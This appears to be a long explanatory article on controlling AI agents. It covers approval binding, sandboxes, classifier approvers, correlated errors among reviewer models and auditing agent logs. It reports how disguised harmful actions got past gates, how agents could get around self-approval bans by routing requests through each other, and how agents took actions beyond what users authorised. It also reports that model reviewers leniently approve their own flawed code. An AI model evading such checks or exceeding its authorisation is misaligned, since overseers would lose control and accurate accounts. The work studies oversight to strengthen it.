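Jing's approval binding uses a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. Any change to the file gives a different digest. Let *f* be the script when the gate approved it, *f′* the script when the executor is about to run it, and *H* the function that computes the digest. The executor runs *f′* only if

*H*(*f′*) = *H*(*f*)

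and the log shows no earlier use of the same approval.

Both conditions came from failures in testing. Jing's first version computed a digest of the request but not of the file, so a script that changed after approval could still run. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven altered scripts deleted the decoy. After Jing corrected this, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Once Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked every attempt.

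The digest alone would not protect the melting points from a repeated run. The approved script correctly converts a melting point of 212 °F to 100 °C. If the agent runs the same script again, the script treats 100 as a Fahrenheit value and replaces it with 37.8. The script is unchanged, so its digest still matches, and only the single-use rule stops the second run. The executor itself records that the approval has been used, so a failure in a later step cannot leave the approval valid.

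If the connection breaks partway through a change, a single-use approval is spent but nobody knows whether the change happened. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, addresses this case in proposed rules for organisations that switch between agents from different companies. Because a missing reply does not prove that an action failed, the organisation's own system should record the outcome as unknown, hold back any work that might conflict with the action, and use evidence, such as the table's contents, to settle what happened. Majid had not yet built the system. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing agents' permissions, includes a theorem that each approval matches one exact call to a tool and that at most one call can use it up, even if the tool then fails.

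Commercial agent tools often use broader approvals. Majid compared their public documentation and found that an approval in DeepSeek's agent covers one call, while one in OpenAI's Codex can cover a single command or a category of commands for the rest of a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules to every call that matches them. A log entry that reads "approved" could therefore mean that someone examined this conversion, or that someone agreed an hour earlier to let the agent edit files.

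Another specification, *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), lets an agent draft a high-risk change, but the agent's own access credentials must not be enough to approve it.

### How Jing tested the design

Jing wrote 313 test cases, each with the answer a sound policy should give, and finalized them before evaluating any version of the system.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless work | 54 |
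| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules | 122 |
| Changes after approval, and forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Faults such as a missing rule file or a log that cannot be written | 32 |

Five of the 122 disguised operations could not have run on any system, so Jing calculated the success rates from the other 117.

Jing then ran the cases through eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no gate to the full design inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files and connections a program can reach. Most variants differ from the previous one in several ways, but one adds only a check of the file's digest just before execution, and another adds only the sandbox.

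The tests had no person to answer when the gate returned "ask", so Jing counted every such case as executed. This models an agent that approves its own request, which could happen if one agent runs unattended with access to the approval step. The assumption is pessimistic for harmful actions, because an attentive person would have refused some of them, and optimistic for harmless work, because a task that would have interrupted someone counts as completed without trouble.

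### What the gate stopped and what the sandbox stopped

| Variant | Disguised harmful actions that succeeded | Changes after approval and misused approvals blocked | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | No approval step | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Full architecture with file check before execution | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
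| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

"Succeeded" here means that the system permitted the action. Jing inferred most of the consequences and ran only some of the actions.

Of the 117 disguised actions, 115 succeeded with no gate, 51 with the simple gate, 36 with the full architecture and 9 with the sandbox. Each variant stopped every action that the one before it had stopped. The file check didn't change how many disguised actions succeeded, because it only detects changes made after approval. Among the 31 cases it was meant for, it raised the number handled correctly from 19 to 28.

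A variant that accepted only typed requests let through 22.2% of the 18 disguised actions that could take that form (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 45.2%), compared with 30.8% for the full architecture. With so few actions and such a wide interval, the study gives a good reason to use typed requests but little evidence of how much they help.

In the final design, 17 of 74 openly dangerous operations (23.0%) got through, a higher rate than for disguised ones. In some of these cases, the gate may have correctly returned "ask", which the counting rule treated as an execution. An organisation with a reliable human approver might do better, but one that lets the agent answer these questions itself should expect roughly the reported rate.

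The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised actions that the full architecture had let through. This gain comes from least privilege, not separation of duties, since no second party has to agree. The sandbox intervenes when an action reaches a file, so the wording of the request matters much less than it does for the gate, which has to predict from the request what the action will do. Jing makes this point and warns that crediting the final 7.7% to the architecture would overstate what the division of roles achieves. The sandbox appears only in the last variant, so the results do not show how well it would have done without the gate.

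For a shared table, the nearest equivalent is a database account that can write only to a draft copy. If a laboratory gave its agent full access to the table and relied on a gate to catch bad requests, it would lose the restriction that stopped three quarters of what remained.

The 7.7% is partly a model's prediction. Jing first calculated how the sandbox should respond, then ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox on a relocated copy of the system. The sandbox's response could be judged for 66 of them, and five of those took effect (7.6%). The calculation had also predicted five successes among the 94, but none of them was among the five that occurred, so the two rates agree mostly by luck. Of the five that occurred, three deleted files inside the area where the agent was allowed to work, one gave an unreliable result because of files the agent had created for itself, and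 one deleted a decoy outside that area without being refused.

A further experiment gives firmer evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran the same actions with the sandbox on and off and obtained 88 usable pairs. In 45 pairs, the action ran without the sandbox and failed with it, and no pair showed the reverse.

The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals of harmless tasks. The calculation gave 11 refusals out of 54, but Jing reviewed them and found that five involved only reading, which the real sandbox allows. The other six, which make up the 11.1%, occurred because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted places, so the gate allowed some tasks that the sandbox then refused. Matching the lists should remove at least some of these refusals without weakening either control.

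Checks outside the model do not always reduce the amount of work done. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks on an agent's tool calls and database state raised task success on one benchmark by stopping errors that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

### Records lost from the log

When one program at a time wrote to the log, it held a complete record of every decision, execution and result in the variants with the full architecture. With several writers at once, it lost records without any warning:

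- two writers lost 9.66%
- four writers lost 21.93%
- eight writers lost 31.32%

Jing fixed this by adding a lock that lets only one program write at a time and by making each program wait until its record had reached the disk. Losses then fell to zero in tests with one, two, four and eight writers, each repeated five times. Each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Losing log records affects approval as well as later investigation, because the executor checks the log to see whether an approval has been used. If the record of the Fahrenheit script's first run went missing, a second run could pass the check. Jing does not report that this happened. The system also skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so it needed a separate count of them to reveal gaps. Even a complete log can contain false entries, which limits what an auditor can prove from it.

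Checking approvals also became slower as the log grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing then changed the search to start from the end of the file, which cut the time to under one millisecond. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that size in a month or two.

### How far the results reach

Jing alone designed the system, wrote its rules, devised the attacks and scored the outcomes. Fixing the cases in advance and publishing every result reduces the room for favourable choices, but someone else might have thought of other attacks. All the tests ran on one Windows computer. The longest lasted about a day, so the tests cannot show whether people would loosen the rules over months of use.

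The 313 cases were ready-made actions, not the output of a working agent. They tested the gate, the executor and the sandbox, but not how often a planner proposes something harmful or whether the auditor notices problems in the log.

Jing also did not test agents acting together. This is a serious omission because separation of duties fails if the parties collude. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, agents can get around the ban on self-approval by routing requests through each other. Jing did not test whether an agent could persuade a person to grant it wider access, either. In the unattended case, the agent asked once for more access, and the system refused because nobody was there to approve.

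### Instructions as a substitute for enforcement

A much simpler control would be to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave three models that instruction and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. The models' results in the table are based on the majority answer for each case.

| Control | Disguised harmful actions that succeeded | Harmless tasks not carried out |
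|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Instruction to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| Instruction to GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Jing's design with the sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The samples differ, and Jing therefore treats the comparison as an indication of direction and not of size.

Counting "ask" as executed is a bigger problem here than in the main test, because the instruction was to seek approval. A model that asked before a dangerous action did what it was told, but Jing's scoring still counts the action as a success for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra's 100% means only that it never refused outright, since 32.7% of its answers across all the cases were requests for confirmation. The scoring also leaves out the burden of confirmation requests on harmless tasks. DeepSeek's model asked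 for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on those tasks, and all of these calls count as carried out.

The instruction still often failed. Even if GPT-6 Astra chose to execute every harmless task, at least 59% of its answers on the other 120 cases were also to execute without asking anybody. According to Jing, it took the request to carry out an action as approval for that action. This is again self-approval by the requester, since no second person had agreed.

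The models were also inconsistent. Jing set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero, yet all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A fixed rule might be wrong about the melting points, but it would make the same error every time, and somebody could find and correct it.

A separate test avoids the problem of how to count a question. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models an explicit list of permitted tools and 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using forbidden ones. Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37.0%. When a program between the model and the tools hid the forbidden ones, the rate was zero, as it would be for any model. The three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to choose a tool on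 every task, so the nonzero rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Some evidence favours instructions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, a 2026 study, tested notices that a computer displays to agents as they connect. Claude Code agents stopped when a notice denied them access, even when their prompt said the owner had authorised the task. The task was a harmless check of free disk space, so the agents had little reason to press on. Still, a clear notice at the point of access can work, and a laboratory could reasonably add one to its table as an extra precaution.

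Even a perfectly obedient model cannot reliably follow some rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a model told to follow a policy must apply it without seeing the data fields the policy depends on. If the curator has frozen some rows for an audit and the agent's view of the table omits the column that marks them, the agent cannot tell which rows the instruction "do not change frozen rows" covers. A check inside the database can enforce the rule because it can read that column.

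Security guidance has moved in the same direction. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a community catalogue of testable security requirements for AI systems. Jing cites its requirement that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, must enforce decisions about what an agent may access.

### L3M: an approval that lasts until the file changes

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that runs agents and carries out their requests. The system is written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs, and separation of duties is one of its design rules.

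An agent in L3M may edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but only a person can "bless" it. The blessing stores a digest of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, where no agent can change it. Agents can then run the Makefile any number of times until any edit withdraws the blessing, whereas Jing's approvals expire after one use. A lasting approval suits a build, which should give the same result each time, but not the Fahrenheit script, which does damage on its second run.

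L3M also limits an agent's power to change the rules. An agent can create another agent and pass on some of its own permissions, but it cannot grant permissions to itself. Eisenach and colleagues proved this, along with a limit on the permissions an agent's descendants can hold. The proofs cover individual checks in the code that runs. They argue only informally that the checks together secure the whole system, and this argument does not cover an agent that a person has given unrestricted access to the computer.

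Eisenach and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduced L3M's performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with three attempts at each task. L3M scored 41.7% when agents could run any command without review, and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the system could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance. The researchers describe this as keeping about two thirds of the work, though the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. Claude Code scored 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off, but its lead over L3M doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions, because L3M's developers had not yet tuned their system.

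Reviewing commands reduced completed work less than removing them did. With a second model reviewing each command, the score stayed about the same. The two models still disagreed on 2.4% of reviewed commands. L3M can ask a person to decide in such cases, but no person made that decision in these runs. The system automatically approved all of these commands in one set of runs and rejected them all in another. The reviews added roughly 85% more model calls. The experiment measured whether agents finished their tasks, but not how many harmful commands the reviewer would have caught.

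### When the approved file stays the same

L3M's blessing covers included files and scripts because a digest of one file does not protect against changes in another. Suppose the conversion script reads the forty row numbers from a separate list. If somebody adds ten rows to the list after the curator approves the script, the script converts fifty values and its digest still matches. Jing's binding covers the file about to run, so it would not detect this change unless the list was part of that file.

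Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens in 20 public software projects. Of 5,251 saved changes, 542 altered at least one file that an automated run would read. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the main file that a reviewer would approve stayed the same. All were ordinary development work with no attacker involved. The share varied widely between projects, and three projects supplied 203 of the 296 cases, but the share was still at least 43.6% when any single project was left out.

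Hossen's remedy is to tie the approval to every file that the run is set up to read. A standing approval of this kind would have needed renewal after about one in ten changes. Approving a snapshot of the whole project is simpler and leaves nothing out, but any later edit, even an unrelated one, ends the approval.

The hard part is listing the files. Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, and in 59 of 62 runs they included every file that a manual audit identified. They computed the digest correctly in 61. But two records for the same task left out all 42 of the files that determined what the run would create, and they looked as sound as the others. Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the tool's own record of what it reads. The agent's list can serve as a suggestion. For the melting points, the curator could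 avoid most of the problem by requiring the script to contain the row numbers, or by approving the forty new values directly.

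## When the approver is another model or a hurried person

Approval binding guarantees that the content that takes effect is exactly what someone approved, but not that the approval was sound. A laboratory could tie its curator's approval to the exact forty melting points and still store wrong values. She might have clicked "approve" without opening the instrument files, or left the review to a model that made the same mistake as the agent.

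### How much a second reviewer adds

As in the earlier example with the melting points, wrong changes get through at the author's error rate, *e*, times the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, *m*:

*e* × *m*

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume an author who makes 1,000 changes and gets 5% of them wrong.

| Reviewer | *m* | Wrong changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
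| None | 100% | 50 |
| Independent of the author | 20% | 10 |
| Shares the author's blind spots | 60% | 30 |

Both reviewers' logs show a second approver for every change, but one reviewer lets through three times as many errors as the other.

The value of *m* depends on how accurate the reviewer is and on how far its mistakes overlap with the author's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which each wrongly accepts them, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Both models accept a false claim at the rate

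*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. If the author's rate is 5% and the reviewer's is 20%, a correlation of only 0.23 raises the result from 1% to 3%, the same as raising *m* from 20% to 60%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of pairs drawn from 15 open models. The 60% reviewer in the table could therefore be the 20% reviewer with about as much correlation as those pairs showed. Those models only judged fixed claims, so the overlap may be larger when one model reviews another's work.

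Reviewers also reject correct changes. The author in the example makes 950 correct changes, so a reviewer that wrongly rejects one in ten sends back 95, nearly twice the number of bad ones. A reviewer can reach a low *m* by rejecting almost everything, so *m* is of little use without the rate of false rejections.

### What people do with permission prompts

For most of its history, Claude Code asked its user for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

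A perfectly attentive user would also accept 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless, so these rates do not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more telling. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. A plan describes a whole piece of work, whereas permission prompts can arrive hundreds of times a day in the middle of other tasks.

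Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Users also rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki of an Anthropic report from February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences, since manual approval was then the default, according to the report's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.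 They seem to move from approving actions in advance to interrupting when something looks wrong. This can work for slow, reversible tasks, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### Claude Code's automatic approver

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. An action passes through these steps:

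1. Claude Code immediately allows actions that it treats as low-risk, such as reading files and editing files inside the project folder.
2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first pass gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
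4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the March version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the explanations and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A curator who reads only the agent's summary can still be argued into a bad decision.

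The drawback of this independence is that the classifier cannot tell whether the forty values were really in Fahrenheit, because it does not receive the file. The conversion would probably not reach the classifier anyway, since edits inside the project folder skip it. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control. Auto mode therefore controls which actions an agent may take, much like Jing's gate, and a laboratory that uses it still needs somebody to approve the data.

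In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

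The second pass removes nearly all of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Jing found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra.

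### People and the classifier on the same commands

The August figures come from a larger and more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

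Paid testers on a practice project have less at stake than people working on their own data, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, but the gap is too large for these facts to explain all of it. The study is good evidence that a hurried person makes a poor approver, though it doesn't show that the classifier matches a careful one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

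The published counts also show that these testers would have added little as a second approver. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. With both approvals required, 110 of the 1,053 commands would have gone through (10.4%), compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. For a tester working behind the classifier, *m* was about 95%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

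Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still started with manual approval.

### The case for letting a model approve

Much of the case for AI approval comes from the tester study. A model does not tire, so it checks the fiftieth command as carefully as the first. It is also fast. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. A person who must approve every step of several parallel sessions either delays them all or stops reading the requests.

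Models can also find errors that people miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs from the history of open-source projects and asked review agents to examine the changes that had introduced them. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, so it would have added something to the original human review.

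*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. Yang and colleagues' results do not support that claim. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on private code from a large company, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Their test counted the known bugs an agent named, but not the correct changes it would have delayed. The models' answers in Jing's test were also not always consistent.

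### Models that share mistakes

An approver model is most useful if it makes mistakes on different items from the author. This matters in practice because GitHub has an option to let Copilot approve pull requests. Research on multiple-choice tests gives reason to doubt that models' mistakes differ in this way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did accurate models, even from different companies.

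This overlap distorts judging. If the judge's own answer to a question is C and the model under test also answers C, the judge marks it correct, even when the right answer is B. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated stronger models because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

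Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity starts with how often two models agree and removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models with no answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is because better models tend to be more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version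 of the questions.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of φ, is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven. "Wrong" means that they disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Those people were divided on some of the questions, so part of the judges' shared error may be a reasonable minority view.

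The models in these three studies are older than those in use in late 2026. Newer models may not overlap any less, because both Kim and Goel found more overlap among more capable models.

### When a model reviews its own work

A model is more lenient towards something it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. A model rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time when it saw them in a fresh conversation, 92% when it rated each fix in the turn after writing it, and 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code in the conversation where it had written the code than in a fresh one.

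The bias came from reviewing the code in the same conversation in which the model had written it. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and allowing more reasoning did not reliably help. An agent's approval of its own work at the end of a task is therefore especially weak evidence, and moving the review to a separate context is an easy improvement.

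A fresh conversation does not remove the blind spots that come from the model itself. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten current models to judge finished code without telling them who wrote it. Each model reviewed 2,180 programs. Half contained real mistakes that agents had submitted as finished work, and each of these had a correct counterpart by the same agent. The table covers five of the ten models.

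| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted (*m*) | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest *m* only because it rejected most programs. It accepted 40.4% of the wrong programs and 41.6% of the correct ones, which is little better than approving at random at the same overall rate. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling a wrong program from its correct counterpart, but it did so for only 18.8% of the pairs.

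Reviewers accepted more of their own wrong programs than other models', even though they weren't told who wrote each one. The three GPT models each accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. On this evidence, the invented 60% for a reviewer with shared blind spots is generous.

In other studies, model reviewers caught almost all faulty work but also rejected some correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work on statistical scripts in which model reviewers almost always detected planted flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. A planted flaw or a bug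 in a short exercise is often easy to spot, while the mistakes in BOBA were ones an agent had missed before treating its work as finished. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of reviewers for hardware designs, found that testing with artificial bugs had hidden how often reviewers missed real ones. An organisation that wants to know whether a model can approve its agents' work should test it on errors those agents have made.

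### Does a different model help?

Using a reviewer from another developer is the most popular remedy, and several groups have tested it. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between models from different developers (0.26) than between models from the same developer (0.36). These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activations, not from the models' text answers. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second type of classifier.

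The formula shows why the gain is small. In the invented example with error rates of 5% and 20%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the wrong changes that get through from 4.1% to 3.3%. Halving the reviewer's error rate instead reduces them to 2.9%. A laboratory should look first for an accurate reviewer and then, among equally accurate ones, prefer one from a different developer.

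An experiment supports this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% |
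| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's solutions, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that worked. Under separation of duties, a reviewer that rewrites a change becomes an author, and here nobody approved the rewrites. Limiting the reviewer to accepting a solution or returning it with comments would have avoided this problem.

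*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the best result for adding a different model as a reviewer. Two reviews, one by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different models. The study also found no significant difference between fresh and continuing sessions, which weakens the case for giving the reviewer a separate context. The study was small, with 30 items all written by one model, and an unaudited program decided which findings matched the planted errors.

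### Fixed checks and scarce human attention

A deterministic check can avoid misunderstandings that models share if its standard of correctness comes from outside the models. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 successive requests on the same project and ran hidden tests, written by the project's developers, after each one. When an agent failed, it learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. The share of projects that worked at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average. Telling the agent which tests had failed was more effective than repeating the bare message.

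Tests that a model writes for itself are much less useful. Nearly all the reviewers in BOBA wrote and ran tests, but only 2% to 13% of those test suites failed the wrong program and passed its correct counterpart. The coding agent that rejected all 157 faulty programs executed commands in 171 runs. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix before running anything, so it never tested the original.

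For the melting points, a short script could compare each converted value with the instrument file and reject any that differ by more than a set tolerance. It would catch the three rows that were already in Celsius every time, but it would miss any problem that nobody had written a check for, such as a contaminated sample.

The remaining remedy, reserving human review for consequential changes, has the least direct evidence. The decline over a session suggests that people do better with fewer prompts, but even early in a session Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Approvers therefore also need a reason to check and the information to check against. The laboratory could ask the curator for one decision about the whole conversion and show the old value, the new value and the instrument reading side by side for each row.

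The laboratory can estimate its own *m* by the method Anthropic used. Someone occasionally puts a known error into a draft, records whether the approver catches it, and removes it before the change takes effect. Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate will probably be too optimistic.

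## What an auditor can establish from an agent's log

A laboratory might state in a paper that a person approves every change its agent makes to the table of melting points. An auditor who checks this a year later has to rely on records, many written by the agent's own software. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

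Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when someone has specified four things before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. A claim such as "our agent is safe" is not auditable because it leaves these unspecified. The verdict on an auditable claim can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

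### One claim about March

In the researchers' worked case, an invented firm uses an agent to summarise and e-mail documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The researchers narrow this to a claim an auditor can check. For every e-mail with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have approved a grant covering it before the agent sent it. A grant is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest.

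Three systems hold the evidence. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external e-mail must pass through, records the deliveries. The researchers then vary what the auditor has:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
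| For one e-mail, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | This e-mail complied, but the claim needs every other e-mail matched too |
| For a second e-mail, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | The claim is contradicted |
| For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this e-mail |
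| The agent's signed log lists three e-mails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth, since a person may have used the agent's account |

A single e-mail sent without approval contradicts the claim that every e-mail was approved, whereas supporting the claim takes evidence about all of them. The lost log is a failure of record-keeping, but it does not show that anyone sent an e-mail without approval. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching and have not tested the method on a real agent.

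In their view, agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice. An independent record must cover every action. The approval must be tied to the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient. The auditor must establish that the log is complete as well as unaltered.

### Two histories, one log

The first condition follows from a short proof, which also applies to the melting points. Suppose the agent's log contains forty entries, each for a conversion that the curator approved. At least two histories fit this log:

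1. The agent changed those forty rows and nothing else. The laboratory's claim is true.
2. The agent changed those forty rows and also a forty-first, which nobody had approved, and wrote no entry for it. The claim is false.

The auditor receives the same forty entries in both cases. Let *L*(*w*) be the records that history *w* leaves behind, and let *R* be the auditor's rule for turning records into a verdict. If

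*L*(*w*₁) = *L*(*w*₂), then *R*(*L*(*w*₁)) = *R*(*L*(*w*₂))

so the rule must give one verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict, can therefore only return "undecidable".

The argument applies to honest agents too, because it requires only that the agent could have left something out. The two logs are identical, so a more careful reader could not tell them apart.

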